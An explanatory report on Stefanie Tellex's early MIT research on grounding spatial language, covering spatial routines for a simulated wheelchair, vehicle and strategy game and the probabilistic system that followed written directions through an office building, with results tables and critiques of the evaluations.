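# Stefanie Tellex's early MIT research on spatial language and following directions

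## The problem of connecting spatial words to places and movements

Spatial language describes location, geometry and movement, in phrases such as "down the hall", "past the door" and "across the kitchen". Between 2005 and 2010 Stefanie Tellex, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, built a series of computer systems that worked out which places or movements such phrases referred to. Deb Roy of the Media Lab supervised the research, and Thomas Kollar and Nicholas Roy of MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL) worked with her on the later part. Different systems steered a simulated wheelchair, moved the units in a computer game, followed written directions through an office building and searched video recorded in a home.

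Tellex's 2006 master's thesis, *Grounding Language in Spatial Routines*, compares what a listener does on hearing "Go left" in two places. In a room, the command means moving towards the left, perhaps to an exit on that side. At a T-shaped junction, it means going forward to the crossing and then turning left. A machine that always turned ninety degrees on the spot and then drove on would do roughly the right thing in the room, but in the corridor leading to the junction it would head for the wall. No other fixed angle would work better, because the right movement depends on the layout around the listener, which the command doesn't describe.

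Tellex and Roy (2006), in *Spatial Routines for a Simulated Speech-Controlled Vehicle*, had drawn the same contrast a few months earlier with "Go right". They had also asked six people to talk a human driver through a simulated maze. Many of the instructions amounted to "left", "right" or "straight", and the exact goal depended on the situation. Things other than walls can matter too. For example, how a person obeys "sneak into the room" depends on whether the room has people or windows in it.

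### Grounding, figure and landmark

Researchers use "grounding" to mean linking a word or phrase to the things, places or movements in the world that it refers to. Tellex illustrated it with the sentence "He's going across the kitchen" in *Natural Language and Spatial Reasoning*, a set of slides proposing the doctoral thesis of the same name. To ground that sentence in a video, a system has to pick out the person, locate the kitchen in the picture, and decide whether English speakers would call the person's path "across".

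A dictionary does none of this because it explains words with other words, and several formal accounts of meaning have the same limitation. Tellex gives the example of Cyc, a database of knowledge in logical form. Its functions for spatial relations are explained in English, but they include nothing a computer could run on the positions of two objects to check whether the relation holds. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka searched for a small set of words that could define every other word in any language. The set includes "above", "near" and "side", which she leaves undefined except intuitively. Tellex wanted to define such words, and wrote her definitions as operations on sensor data.

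The linguist Leonard Talmy uses "figure" for the thing whose position or path a speaker describes and "ground" for the object that serves as the point of reference. The later MIT work uses "landmark" instead of "ground", and this report does the same. In "The marines are above the base", the marines are the figure and the base is the landmark. The spatial relation is the geometric relation between the two, which English usually expresses with a preposition. Commands often leave the figure unstated, as in "Go down the hallway", where the figure is an implicit "you".

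Some prepositions, such as "in front of", locate an object, while others describe the shape or direction of a movement. Kollar, Tellex and colleagues found in their main joint paper of 2010, *Toward Understanding Natural Language Directions*, that almost all of the most frequent spatial prepositions in their collection of written directions describe movement. For these prepositions, the figure is a whole path, which a computer can store as a sequence of points, and the landmark is a point or an outline on the map.

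Talmy also tried to state what particular prepositions require. For "across", one condition is that the axes of figure and landmark be "roughly perpendicular". That is precise enough for a linguist, but a program also needs a procedure for finding the axis of a kitchen and a limit on how far from a right angle still counts as rough. Tellex's doctoral thesis, *Natural Language and Spatial Reasoning* (2010), presents the work as an attempt to turn such theories into computations, with the tolerances learned from examples that people had labelled.

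Barbara Landau and Ray Jackendoff separated recognising objects from specifying paths and locations, and Tellex and Roy concentrated on paths and locations. Their simulated vehicle sensed only distances to obstacles, and it could not reliably identify the object in a command such as "Go to the object". The master's thesis avoided the recognition problem by using a computer game whose software supplied labelled maps of the units and the terrain. Landau and Jackendoff also listed fewer than sixty spatial prepositions in English, including "betwixt" and "in back of", so modelling them one at a time is a finite task.

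The psychologists Kenny Coventry and Simon Garrod found that the use of "in", "over" and "under" depends partly on how the objects function together, not only on geometry. In a related experiment, people watched a teapot pouring liquid towards a container and judged sentences such as "The teapot is over the bowl". Whether the liquid reached the container affected their judgements of "over" and "under", but not of "above" and "below". Coventry was a reader of Tellex's master's thesis, which discusses the finding, but in 2010 Tellex still listed such functional effects as future work.

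### What earlier systems could do

Computers had obeyed spatial commands since about 1970, when Terry Winograd built SHRDLU. The program worked in a simulated world of children's blocks, where it carried out orders such as "Pick up the big red block" and answered questions such as "What does the box contain?" Winograd defined words by small programs. Tellex did the same with programs called spatial routines, but built them from a common set of operations on sensor data. According to the doctoral thesis, a larger difference from earlier systems for small worlds was that Tellex used unedited language from people who had not helped build the system and who were describing real buildings and real movement.

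Robotic wheelchairs operated in real surroundings, but their commands took little account of those surroundings. According to Tellex and Roy, "hard left" made RobChair turn 20 degrees and "soft left" made it turn 10. NavChair turned 30 degrees for "left". Both chairs avoided obstacles. NavChair also estimated from its position whether it should be passing through a door or following a wall, and switched mode accordingly, but its left and right commands took no account of openings or junctions. A third chair, Holly Yanco's Wheelesley, followed hallways on its own when moving forward, but Yanco had not given it a speech interface.

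Tellex and Roy considered Coyote, a mobile robot built by Marjorie Skubic and colleagues, the closest system to their own. It could obey "Go to the right of the object" and describe where objects lay around it. Coyote computed spatial relations from its sensor data without using the person's words, then matched the relations to those words. Tellex and Roy suspected that this would scale badly, because the robot has to search all possible relations for the one the speaker meant. Their own system started with the words and then turned to the sensor data.

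Two other groups had worked on whole routes. *Mobile Robot Programming Using Natural Language* (Lauria, Bugmann and colleagues, 2002) describes the work of Guido Bugmann's group at Plymouth with a miniature town. The town measured 170 by 120 centimetres, and the robot that drove through it had a base 8 centimetres square and carried a colour camera. Twenty-four speakers each described six routes, 144 in all. The researchers told two-thirds of the speakers that a human operator in another room would later drive the robot by their instructions, seeing only the camera picture. This encouraged them to speak as they would to a person and to take the robot's point of view.

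Tellex reports that in the results the group published in 2004, people reached the goal on 83% of the routes. The robot reached it on 63%, running programs that the researchers had written by hand from the instructions. Tellex adds that the group did not report how often the whole system, from instruction to arrival, succeeded on routes set aside during development. However, *Walk the Talk* (MacMahon, Stankiewicz and Kuipers, 2006) cites the same 2004 paper as finding that 14% of the automatically translated programs would have led the robot to the goal. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If the 14% figure is right, translating speech into programs caused far more failures than driving the robot.

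Matt MacMahon's system, MARCO, followed typed directions through three virtual buildings. MacMahon and Stankiewicz (2006) explain how they collected the directions in *Human and Automated Indoor Route Instruction Following*. Six people explored each building until they could find their way efficiently between seven named positions, and then typed routes from memory. Thirty-six others tried to follow these directions. The writers' styles ranged from bare lists of moves to descriptions full of lamps, chairs and coloured floors, and some of the directions contained mistakes.

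People reached the right place on 69% of trials and MARCO on 61%. MacMahon and colleagues found no significant difference between the two on the instructions that readers had rated best. Much of MARCO's success came from filling in steps the writer had left out. For example, "At the corner, turn left" assumes that the follower will first walk to the corner. A version of MARCO that executed only explicit actions succeeded on 28% of trials.

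The 61% needs some qualification because MARCO started from grammatical analyses that the researchers had checked by hand, so parsing errors could not hurt it. It also had no camera and received its view of the building as an ordered list of symbols for floors, walls and furniture. Tellex notes that this representation might work less well in a less orderly environment, and objects that MacMahon's group did not test on held-out data. MARCO also reduced every instruction to turning, travelling on a constant heading, checking a view or declaring the goal reached. "Go behind the block" fits none of these, since the follower has to curve round the block to get there.

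The 63% and the 61% are not comparable because the towns, buildings and inputs were so different. The human scores are more useful to later work. People failed in nearly a third of their attempts to follow MacMahon's directions, so a machine's score on ordinary people's directions means little without a human score on the same text.

### The working method

Tellex describes the strategy of the doctoral thesis as dividing the problem of language understanding vertically instead of horizontally. A horizontal slice might be a model of words alone, which would cover much of English but connect none of it to anything outside the text. The vertical slice takes a narrow part of the language and connects it to data from the world.

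The procedure in the proposal slides is to pick a subset of language, collect a corpus of commands or descriptions produced by people, write a program that understands the language in the corpus, measure how well it works and analyse why. Tellex adds that this should be done in more than one domain, to check that the ideas are not peculiar to one application. For the doctoral thesis, Tellex settled on robot directions and video search because they were similar enough to share machinery and different enough to force some generalisation. Tellex gives failures as much attention as successes, and credits Boris Katz, a member of the thesis committee, with the advice to look at where the system breaks "and say why".

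Bugmann's group had already given the name corpus-based robotics to the method of collecting the language first, and Kollar and colleagues say that they follow it. The drawback is that people who do not know what a machine can handle will say things it cannot. Tellex says that a constant theme of the work is the struggle to balance open-ended language against the limits of the system's sensing and understanding.

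### Who did what, 2005 to 2010

The first publication, Tellex and Roy's paper on the simulated vehicle, appeared at a conference in early March 2006, so they presumably did most of the work in 2005. The master's thesis followed in August 2006 and applied the same approach to a strategy game in which a player commands an army. In 2007, Tellex and Roy published a shorter account of the game system, *Grounding Language in Spatial Routines*.

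By 2009, Tellex and Deb Roy at the Media Lab had published a paper on spatial prepositions for video search. At CSAIL, Kollar and Nicholas Roy, with Yuan Wei and Emma Brunskill, had built a system that followed directions using only the landmarks in them. In *Natural Language and Spatial Reasoning*, the written thesis proposal of 13 October, Tellex (2009) brought both tasks under a single model of spatial meaning.

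Kollar, Tellex, Deb Roy and Nicholas Roy published the direction-following paper in 2010, with a note that the first two had contributed equally. According to Tellex's slides, her thesis covered the geometric measurements that define prepositions and the analysis of which ones work. Kollar's covered grounding landmark words using labelled photographs from the website Flickr, and planning how to find objects. Kollar and Tellex shared credit for the probabilistic model and the spatial description clause, the four-part unit into which the system breaks directions. Kollar, Brunskill, Sachi Hemachandra and Nicholas Roy had collected the directions.

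Most of the money for the doctoral research came from a multi-university project led by Cynthia Breazeal of the Media Lab, with a grant from the US Office of Naval Research. Its goal was a team of robots, some small helicopters and some wheeled humanoids, that could help civilian rescuers after a mass-casualty disaster. Kollar and colleagues imagine one of these robots finding a victim who has seen someone else in the main lobby. The robot asks where the lobby is and has to follow the directions it gets, which are to leave the room, turn right, and go down the hallway past the elevators.

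Tellex and Kollar published two more papers together in 2010. Tellex was first author of the one on video search, written with Kollar, George Shaw, Nicholas Roy and Deb Roy. It won a best student paper award, according to *Understanding Natural Language Commands*, a page from Nicholas Roy's Robust Robotics group. Tellex submitted the doctoral thesis in September. In December, *Grounding Verbs of Motion in Natural Language Commands to Robots*, by Kollar, Tellex and colleagues, addressed commands such as "Follow the person to the kitchen", where the robot must react to someone else's movement and cannot simply follow a route planned in advance.

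## Spatial routines: words defined as small programs

The spatial routines of 2006 adapt an idea from the study of human vision. In *Visual Routines*, Ullman (1983) proposed that people perceive spatial relations by applying short sequences of basic operations to what they see. His suggested operations included tracing a boundary, marking a location, shifting focus to the item that differs from the rest, and spreading activation over an area until it meets an edge.

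Ullman (1996), in *Visual Cognition and Visual Routines*, explained the proposal with a drawing of a closed curve and a small X. People see at a glance whether the X is inside the curve, but a program needs a procedure. It can draw a straight line from the X to a point far outside and count the times the line crosses the curve. An odd number means the X is inside. This method goes wrong if the curve has a gap or other curves lie in the way. The program can instead "colour" outwards from the X until it meets a boundary, then check whether the colour has reached a point known to be outside. Ullman thought that colouring avoided some of these difficulties but still did not match human vision, because simple colouring takes longer on bigger figures, while people hardly slow down.

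Ullman argued that different routines must share the same operations, whatever those really are. A fixed set of operations, combined in different orders, could then pick out an unlimited range of relations. Tellex saw that this would suit language, because phrases get their meanings from the words combined in them. Each spatial routine defines one word. The routines all use the same basic grid operations and pass results in the same few formats, so a computer can combine them to work out what a phrase means.

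### The wheelchair project of 2005

Before the first paper on spatial routines, Tellex built a simulated voice-controlled wheelchair as a term project. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Relational Machines* (2005) lists it among the final projects of a graduate course on machines designed to form relationships with their users. In the April proposal, *MAS 965 Week 1* (2005), Tellex aimed for a chair that riders could direct as if talking to a person pushing it, with commands such as "Take the next right" and "Go across the room". Tellex also asked for comments on an internet forum for wheelchair users. Many worried about safety, and one wondered what would happen when the rider talked to other people. Another, paralysed on one side, said carrying a cup of coffee across the kitchen was "a big deal" with the good hand on the joystick.

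By May the commands had narrowed to going straight, turning and stopping. Tellex (2005), in *Relational Interface for a Voice Controlled Wheelchair*, described separate controllers for different kinds of movement. To find an opening on the right, for example, the program sent out an imaginary ray until it hit a wall, then followed the wall to its end. If there was no doorway, the program placed an imaginary one far ahead. The chair gave a "confused" beep when it failed to recognise a command, a "sad" one after several failures and a "happy" one when it next succeeded. The speech recogniser had trouble with the start of "stop", so Tellex added "whoa" as a backup.

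Four people tried the system. None managed to use "Take a right", which took about two seconds to respond and sometimes failed even then. Tellex thought two of them controlled the chair quite well with simpler commands. A questionnaire found no significant effect of the beeps on how much people trusted the chair, but it was unlikely to find one with so few people.

### From "go right" to a path

In March 2006, Tellex and Roy presented a simulated robotic vehicle that chose its goals by combining definitions of individual words. Its laser rangefinder and sixteen sonar sensors measured the distances to nearby obstacles. The program entered these measurements in an occupancy grid, a map divided into small cells, each marked as occupied or free.

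Such grids came from Hans Moravec's robot laboratory, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Occupancy Grids in 1984*. The laboratory had started using a cheap sonar device made for Polaroid cameras. Its beam was 30 degrees wide, so an echo gave the distance to an obstacle but not its exact direction. Moravec's group combined evidence from many echoes in each cell of the map, and overlapping readings from different places gradually corrected one another. Tellex and Roy's vehicle used only its current readings, so it kept no record of walls it had passed.

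When a user said "Go right", the parser, a program that analyses the grammar of a sentence, turned the command into the nested instruction go(right()). The computer first ran the inner routine, "right", which scored every cell and gave the highest scores to reachable places far to the right. The routine for "go" then took the best-scoring cell as its goal and planned a path there with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. In a corridor leading to a junction, the reachable places on the right are round the corner, so the path first goes forward, and "right" needs no separate definition for corridors.

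The same parts could serve other commands. "Face right" used the scores from "right" but only turned the robot on the spot. Tellex and Roy suggested that "sneak" could be defined like "go" with a different penalty for each part of the path, which would make some routes less attractive than others.

"Go across the room" combines three definitions, go(across(room())). The robot had no map with rooms marked on it, so the routine for "room" collected all the obstacles currently in range and computed their convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around them. The routine for "across" found the shape's centre of mass, the average position of all its cells. It then traced a straight line from the robot through the centre to the far edge. The end of the line became the goal, and "go" planned a path to it.

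This works in a closed room whose walls are all within range, but it can fail when the sensors also pick up a corridor. In a room four metres square, with the robot half a metre inside the middle of one wall and facing in, the line goes straight through the centre to the middle of the opposite wall if the sensors detect nothing else. If a corridor one metre wide runs off to the right for six metres, alongside the near wall, and the sensors pick up all of it, the rubber band has to stretch around its far end as well. The centre of mass then moves about two metres to the right, just outside the room, and the line ends more than two metres beyond the right-hand wall.

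Tellex and Roy reported this kind of error as one of the two main reasons the command failed. The other was that the far walls were sometimes out of range, so the hull left them out and covered only part of the room.

### Testing the vehicle

Tellex and Roy tested three commands in a simulated maze. For each command, they chose twenty random positions that weren't close to walls and a random direction for the robot to face. They typed the commands to keep speech recognition errors out of the results. Five people judged the path the program had planned from each position and the path the robot took in the next 20 seconds.

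Tellex and Roy scored the results in two ways. Under the generous rule, a path was correct if at least one of the five judges approved of it. The strict rule required three. They also used Light's kappa, which averages the agreement between pairs of judges after allowing for chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

| Command | Path | Generous rule | Strict rule | Kappa |
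|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | Planned | 90% | 80% | 0.12 |
| Go left | Actual | 90% | 50% | 0.15 |
| Go right | Planned | 95% | 70% | 0.12 |
| Go right | Actual | 90% | 50% | 0.11 |
| Go across the room | Planned | 50% | 35% | 0.53 |
| Go across the room | Actual | 45% | 0% | 0.09 |

The generous scores are not very informative, because the five judges disagreed so much that it was easy to satisfy one of them. Under the strict rule, the program planned acceptable left and right turns from most positions, but the robot completed only half of them acceptably. The controls tended to fail when the goal was behind the robot or when the robot was close to a wall. For "go across the room", nine of the twenty actual paths satisfied at least one judge, but none satisfied three.

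Some of the bad left and right turns happened when the robot faced a T-shaped junction at an angle. The program then sometimes chose a goal back down the corridor, away from the junction. Another problem was that the simulated camera had a longer range than the laser, so a person could see a doorway and say "go left" when the sensors had not detected it.

Tellex and Roy took the low agreement to mean that they had not defined the judges' task well. The judges saw the floor plan from above, always in the same orientation, so when the robot faced the bottom of the picture, its left was on their right. Tellex and Roy suggested turning each picture to match the robot's starting direction or showing a film from the robot's point of view.

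They did not test a vehicle that simply turned 90 degrees from the same positions, so it is unclear how much the spatial routines improved on that. They said they aimed only to show that routines could produce a working system. Commands that made no sense in the vehicle's surroundings remained a problem, because the vehicle made its best guess when it should have signalled that it could not interpret the command.

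### Commanding an army

For the strategy game in the master's thesis, Tellex defined a larger vocabulary of about thirty words. The player had ten marines, ten assassins and ten flamethrowers, and had to destroy an enemy army of the same size. Each type could easily beat one of the others and lost to the third, as in rock, paper, scissors.

In the command "Move the marines on top above the flamethrowers on the left", the marines are the figure and the flamethrowers are the landmark. The routine for "marines" marked every cell that contained one. "Top" gave higher scores to cells nearer the top of the map. "On" divided the marines into connected groups and chose the group whose centre scored highest. The program found the flamethrowers on the left in the same way. For "above", it scored the cells around them with a model that Terry Regier and Laura Carlson published in 2001, and chose the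 highest-scoring cell as the destination.

Some definitions changed in the move from a single robotic vehicle to an army in a game. With the vehicle, the routine for "across" could start its line from the vehicle itself. In the game, the commander was not one of the units, so the routine could not run until another part of the command had established which units were moving. Other definitions were cruder. "Some" always meant three, and Tellex marked the cells for "lake" and "corner" by hand on the map used in the study.

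Tellex collected commands by recording fourteen games, each played by two people in different rooms. A commander watched the screen and gave spoken orders, and an interpreter carried them out with the mouse and keyboard. Each game had a new commander, but the interpreter was always the same person. He could not speak to the commanders, so one of them asked him to answer a question by making "a little circle motion" with the mouse.

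The games produced 426 commands. Tellex wrote the definitions using seven games with 275 commands and kept the other seven, with 151, for testing. She put any game she had overheard, or that a player had discussed with her afterwards, in the development group, which protected the test from accidental hints. The split was therefore not random, and the two groups were rather different. Commanders in the test games spoke only about half as many words per minute as those in the development games.

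Tellex then filtered the commands automatically. One filter removed 82 that contained "if", "not", "don't", "follow" or a question mark. Another removed 124 that the parser could not analyse, often because they contained unknown words, and a third removed 41 that caused an error when the routines ran. That left 179 commands, or 42% of the total, of which 75 came from the test games. Because the last two filters removed commands on which the system had failed, the ratings cover only commands that it could process from start to finish, and are weak evidence of how well it would have handled everything the commanders said.

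### A significant gain or a slight one?

Tellex compared the spatial routines with a much simpler program. This baseline looked for a direction word such as "left", "north" or "up" and moved the selected units about half a screen that way. If no units were selected, it moved them all. The interpreter from the recorded games watched both programs carry out each command, in random order, and rated them from 1 to 7.

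The spatial routines averaged 4.75 on the commands used for development, and the baseline averaged 3.75. The gap was smaller on the unseen commands, where the routines averaged 4.32 and the baseline 3.86. The p-value for this smaller gap was 0.07, meaning that if the two programs were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large in favour of the routines about 7% of the time.

In the thesis, Tellex called the gain statistically significant. This depended on using a threshold of 10%, where most researchers use 5%, and a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in favour of the routines. Tellex also reported a p-value of 0.135 for the two-tailed test, which allows for a difference in either direction. Neither result passes the 5% threshold. The thesis reports 65,534 degrees of freedom when 75 pairs of ratings allow only 74, but correcting this hardly changes the p-values.

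In the 2007 symposium paper, Tellex and Roy reported the same averages and one-tailed p-value, with no new data, but wrote that the routines had performed "only slightly better" than the baseline. This is a better summary than "significant", since the gap was less than half a point on a seven-point scale and could well have been due to chance.

In the thesis, the routines did not outperform the baseline on unseen commands that contained "left", "right" or a compass direction. They averaged 4.41 and the baseline 4.78, a difference that was not significant. Tellex concluded that the routines' overall advantage came mainly from covering more words. The routines were built mainly to take account of the surroundings, but on these commands doing so brought no measurable benefit over the baseline's method of moving half a screen.

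All the ratings came from one person, the interpreter, whom Tellex chose because she had modelled the system on his responses to commands. The test therefore cannot show whether other people would have agreed with him. He might also have guessed which program he was watching, since the baseline was usually faster. Tellex acknowledged both problems and said there had not been time to recruit more raters.

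The extra vocabulary helped with some commands. "Have everybody go below the lake" scored 7 with the routines and 2 with the baseline, which had no definition for "below" or "lake". "Take four assassins" scored 7 against 1. But "go around to the left this big group of trees" scored 1 with the routines and 7 with the baseline, which just moved the units left. A partly interpreted command could also get a high rating with the routines. "You can go southeast through that little passage" scored 7, although the parser had kept only "go southeast".

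Many of the failures had simple causes. "Move the marines forward" scored 1 because "forward" had not come up in the games used for development. For "move one assassin", the program treated the assassin as the destination and did nothing because no units were selected. Other commands required memory of earlier events in the game, such as an order to send the flamethrowers back to where the enemy had attacked them a minute earlier.

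Tellex and Roy had expected the routines to do best on commands with several nested parts, such as "move the marines on top below the lake", but the commanders seldom spoke like that. Instead, they talked about goals and gave conditional orders. In 2007 Tellex and Roy wrote that defining the words by hand had made the lexicon "too brittle". It failed in situations they had not anticipated and did not adequately cover even the commands they had used to write it. They suggested that a program should learn its definitions from examples, as Tellex's later models of prepositions did.

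## Following written directions through an office building

In March 2010, at a conference in Osaka, Kollar and colleagues presented a system that took written directions, a map and a starting point, and worked out where the writer meant the reader to go. It learned many of its word meanings from data instead of hand-written definitions.

The system grew out of an earlier one described in *Where to go* (Wei, Brunskill and colleagues, 2009). That system treated directions as a sequence of landmarks and searched for the route that best matched them, ignoring verbs and spatial relations. It found the right destination for 47 of the 55 sets of directions that volunteers had managed to follow on the third floor of a university building.

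### Fifteen people, ten routes

For the new study, fifteen people each wrote directions for ten routes on one floor of two adjoining MIT buildings, 150 sets in all. They were mostly students and administrators, and none of them knew the floor beforehand. The researchers gave them a tour, then asked them to write as if directing a friend and let them walk around as they wrote. The researchers didn't mention robots, and they marked places on the map with codes to avoid suggesting what to call them.

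In one set of directions, the reader starts with their back to the windows and walks through "the door near the elevators", then through another door to an intersection just past a whiteboard. The reader then turns left, turns right and enters the second door on the right.

Each writer then tried to follow someone else's directions. An experimenter read the directions aloud and walked behind the follower until they arrived or said they were lost. People successfully followed 85% of the directions. They followed all of those by the best writer but only 30% of those by the worst, so some of the directions were probably too poor for any person or machine to follow.

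The researchers also drove a robot around the floor and recorded measurements from its laser rangefinder and camera. They used these to make an occupancy grid and a semantic map, which also records where recognised objects are. They could then test the program on all 150 sets of directions without running a robot each time.

### Breaking directions into clauses

The system divides directions into spatial description clauses (SDCs), each with four slots: figure, verb, spatial relation and landmark. In "Go down the hallway", "go" is the verb, "down" is the spatial relation and "the hallway" is the landmark. The command leaves out the figure, "you", and other clauses can leave out any of the other slots.

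One SDC can contain another. In "Go through the set of double doors by the red couches", the landmark of "through" is everything from "the set" onwards. This landmark is itself an SDC, with the doors as its figure, "by" as its spatial relation and the couches as its landmark.

Tellex labelled the directions by hand to check that the scheme fitted them. Only about 7% of the words did not fit any slot, and nearly all of these were minor function words. A few kinds of sentence did not fit the scheme, including commands not to do something.

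To find the clauses automatically, the researchers used a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels each item in a sequence while taking its neighbours into account. It labelled each word as part of a figure, verb, spatial relation or landmark, or as none of these. A second step grouped the labelled words into clauses. The researchers had trained the model on directions for a different floor.

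The program produced a sequence of clauses without any nesting, which simplified the later search but lost some information. In the directions with the whiteboard, for example, a human annotator treated "just past a whiteboard" as part of the description of the intersection, but the program made it a separate clause, as if it were another stage of the journey.

Of the clauses the program found, 60% exactly matched those one of the researchers had marked by hand. A second person who annotated the same text also agreed with the first 60% of the time. Even one word on the wrong side of a clause boundary counted as a failure. Most of the program's errors were of this kind, such as leaving the verb out of an otherwise correct clause, and the remaining words could still help to find the route.

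The flat sequence also assumes that people describe a route in the order the follower will walk it. Kollar, Tellex and Roy checked this in a 2010 follow-up, *A Discriminative Model for Understanding Natural Language Route Directions*, and found that 99.6% of 1,460 clauses from the directions were in order.

### How the system scores a path

The program reduced the map to a network of connected places. Each place had four viewpoints, each facing a different direction. A path was a sequence of viewpoints that never revisited a place. The program treated each clause as one step along the path, which was a rough approximation. In the follow-up, the stretch of path that matched a single clause ranged from zero to nearly 41 metres and averaged 5.5.

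For every possible step, the model calculated how well the clause fitted by multiplying four probabilities:

p(clause) = p(figure) × p(verb) × p(spatial relation) × p(landmark)

The model then multiplied the results for all the steps and chose the path with the highest product. Before taking the directions into account, it treated every permitted step as equally likely. Because it handled the four slots separately, the researchers could train a model of "past" once and use it with any landmark, which required much less data than learning whole phrases. The figure was usually "you" and needed no processing. The model treated any other figure like a landmark.

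**Verbs.** The program sorted all verbs into "left", "right" and "straight" by looking for keywords, and used "straight" if it found none. It then compared the angle through which the robot would have to turn during the step with the ideal angle θ for the verb. With angles in degrees, the formula is:

score = 1 − C × |turn − θ| / 180, or 0 if the result is negative

For "left", θ is 90 degrees and C, which sets the penalty for errors, is 2.5. A 60-degree left turn is off by 30 degrees, so it scores 1 − 2.5 × 30/180, or about 0.58. A step with no turn is off by 90 degrees and scores 0. For "straight", θ is 0 and C is only 1.75, so even a 90-degree turn scores about 0.13. The published formula puts ordinary brackets around the difference between the two angles, but it only makes sense if they mean the absolute value, because otherwise a left turn that was too small would score more than 1.

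The semantic map contained 21 types of known object, but the written directions mentioned more than 150 types of landmark, including "a beautiful view of the domes". To infer where the missing landmarks might be, the researchers downloaded the labels of over a million images from the photo-sharing website Flickr and counted how often different labels occurred together. If the directions mentioned a kitchen and the map had none, the model could infer one from a visible microwave. When several known objects were visible, the model used only the one that gave the landmark the highest probability.

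*Learning to Understand Spatial Language for Robotic Navigation and Mobile Manipulation*, Kollar's later doctoral thesis (2011), gives examples of these estimates. If a robot detects a monitor but no sofa or microwave, the probability of a computer is 0.72. If it detects only a microwave, the probability falls to 0.10. The photographs also caused occasional errors. The model gave zebras a slight chance of appearing in a lounge because several people had posted pictures of a "zebra couch".

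Kollar tested this part of the system on ten types of object after removing them from a map with about a hundred labelled types. When the model predicted that a region contained an object, it was right 95% of the time, and it found 74% of the regions that did contain the object. The model had more labelled types to work from in this test than it had for following directions, where 21 were available.

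For "past the door", the model had to estimate whether a step went past something and whether that thing was the door. It could not identify which door the writer meant, so it included every object that might be the landmark. For each object, it multiplied the probability that the step went "past" it by the probability that it was "the door", then added up the results. With invented probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 for each door, a step past one door scores 0.24 and a step past three scores 0.72. The system therefore gave higher scores to paths that passed many doors, which made it more likely to pass the right one. The models for "past" and ten other prepositions came from hand-drawn examples of paths.

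### Searching with a complete map and without one

Global inference searches all paths through a complete map. It works through the clauses in order and keeps the best path found so far to each viewpoint, so it doesn't have to list every route. A path that looks poor at first can still be chosen if the later landmarks match well.

Local inference chooses the best next step from nearby options only, based on the next two clauses of the directions. If the program makes a mistake, it doesn't go back to try another route. This method is more practical for a robot in an unfamiliar building because it doesn't need a finished map.

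Kollar and colleagues counted a path as correct if it ended within 10 metres of the true destination. They could not easily tell which way each writer had imagined the reader facing at the start, so they ran the program from all four directions and scored the results in two ways.

| System | Most probable path | Closest of four paths |
|---|---|---|
| Global inference with spatial relations | 48.0% | 59.3% |
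| Global inference without spatial relations | 48.0% | 54.7% |
| Local inference with spatial relations | 28.0% | 42.0% |
| Local inference without spatial relations | 26.7% | 30.7% |
| Landmarks only (Wei and colleagues) | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| Last clause only | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Random viewpoint | 0.0% | – |

The first column gives the system's success rate when it had to choose one of the four paths itself, using its own probabilities. In the second, the researchers chose the path that ended nearest the true destination, which a robot following directions would not know. At least one of the four paths therefore ended close enough 59.3% of the time. That figure is an upper limit on how often the same system could have succeeded if someone had told it which way to face. The 48.0% is a better estimate of how it would have done without that help.

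The paper's abstract gives a third figure, 60% within 15 metres, but doesn't specify which of the two measures it uses. The extra five metres raised the score from 48% if the figure refers to the most probable path, but added only about one set of directions out of 150 if it refers to the closest of the four paths. Either way, the figure is not directly comparable with the human score of 85%, because people had to find the destination itself, while the program only had to come close, and even ten metres could easily separate one office from another.

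The landmarks-only system did much worse here than in its own study, where it had succeeded on 85% of the directions. That study used directions for a different floor and counted only those that people could follow. The new test also included directions that people couldn't follow.

### Which words helped

Spatial relations mainly helped local inference. They raised its score on the more generous measure from 30.7% to 42.0%, a gain of 17 sets of directions, but the gain was only two sets when the system had to choose its own path. With global inference, they did not change the score for the most probable path and added less than five percentage points on the more generous measure.

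Kollar and colleagues suggested that global inference could often do without spatial relations because it could check what lay beyond a door. If the later landmarks were there, it would go through the door even if it ignored the word "through". Local inference couldn't look that far ahead. On the directions with the whiteboard, the local version without spatial relations stayed in the first room, where a door and a whiteboard were already visible. With spatial relations, it went through the first door and reached the correct destination.

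The largest improvement over the landmarks-only system came from the verbs, which surprised the researchers because their model recognised only three kinds of movement. Even without spatial relations, global inference chose a correct path for 48.0% of the directions, against 34.0% for landmarks alone. But the new system also considered which way the robot was facing, while the old one used landmarks visible in any direction, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the verbs from that of the viewpoints.

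### Carpets, corridors and other failures

Many failures came from landmarks the system could not identify. Several writers mentioned places where the carpet changed colour, but the model could not interpret colours. Some destinations also had few distinguishing features.

The model of spatial relations had another weakness: it treated every landmark as a single point. "Go down the hallway" was probably of little use to it, since it did not represent where the hallway began and ended. In the follow-up, the researchers measured the landmarks mentioned in the directions, and the largest covered 1,964 square metres.

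They also replaced the separately built parts with a model that learned how much weight to give each kind of evidence. They tested it on 59 combinations of directions, paths and landmarks, about half of them deliberately wrong. It got 15% of them wrong, compared with 39% for the earlier model. This task was easier than finding a route, because the program only had to determine whether a given path matched the text, and guessing would have been right about half the time.

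The original test covered one floor, and no robot had to cope with closed doors, people in the way or errors in its estimated position. Kollar later tested the system on a second floor of the same building, the Stata Center. It followed 68% of the directions there and 67% on the original floor, where the landmarks-only system now scored 53%. People followed 86% and 85%, respectively. For these tests, Kollar told the program which ways the writers might reasonably have expected it to face at the start. This cannot explain the whole improvement to 67%, because the 2010 system reached only 59.3% even with the best of all four starting orientations. Other parts of the system had presumably changed too.

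The similar scores suggest that the system had not been fitted too closely to one floor. But the floor Kollar used for the second test, the building's first floor, may not have been completely new to the system. According to Tellex's thesis, the program that extracted the clauses had been trained on directions for that floor.

### A helicopter and a wheelchair

In 2010 the group also adapted the system for a small four-rotor helicopter (Huang, Tellex and colleagues, *Natural Language Command of an Autonomous Micro-Air Vehicle*). They copied the network of places at several heights and added "up", "down", "turn around" and "face" to the verbs. They asked engineering students to write instructions telling a human pilot how to film objects that were hard to see from the ground, such as a hanging sculpture and a wireless router high on a wall.

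This produced 49 commands. The program's paths ended within 10 metres of the object for 71% of the commands from each of two students, but for none from another. The first two had mentioned distinctive things such as a police car, while the third had made many spelling mistakes, described landmarks by colour and sometimes written "right" for "left". According to Kollar, the overall success rate was 40%.

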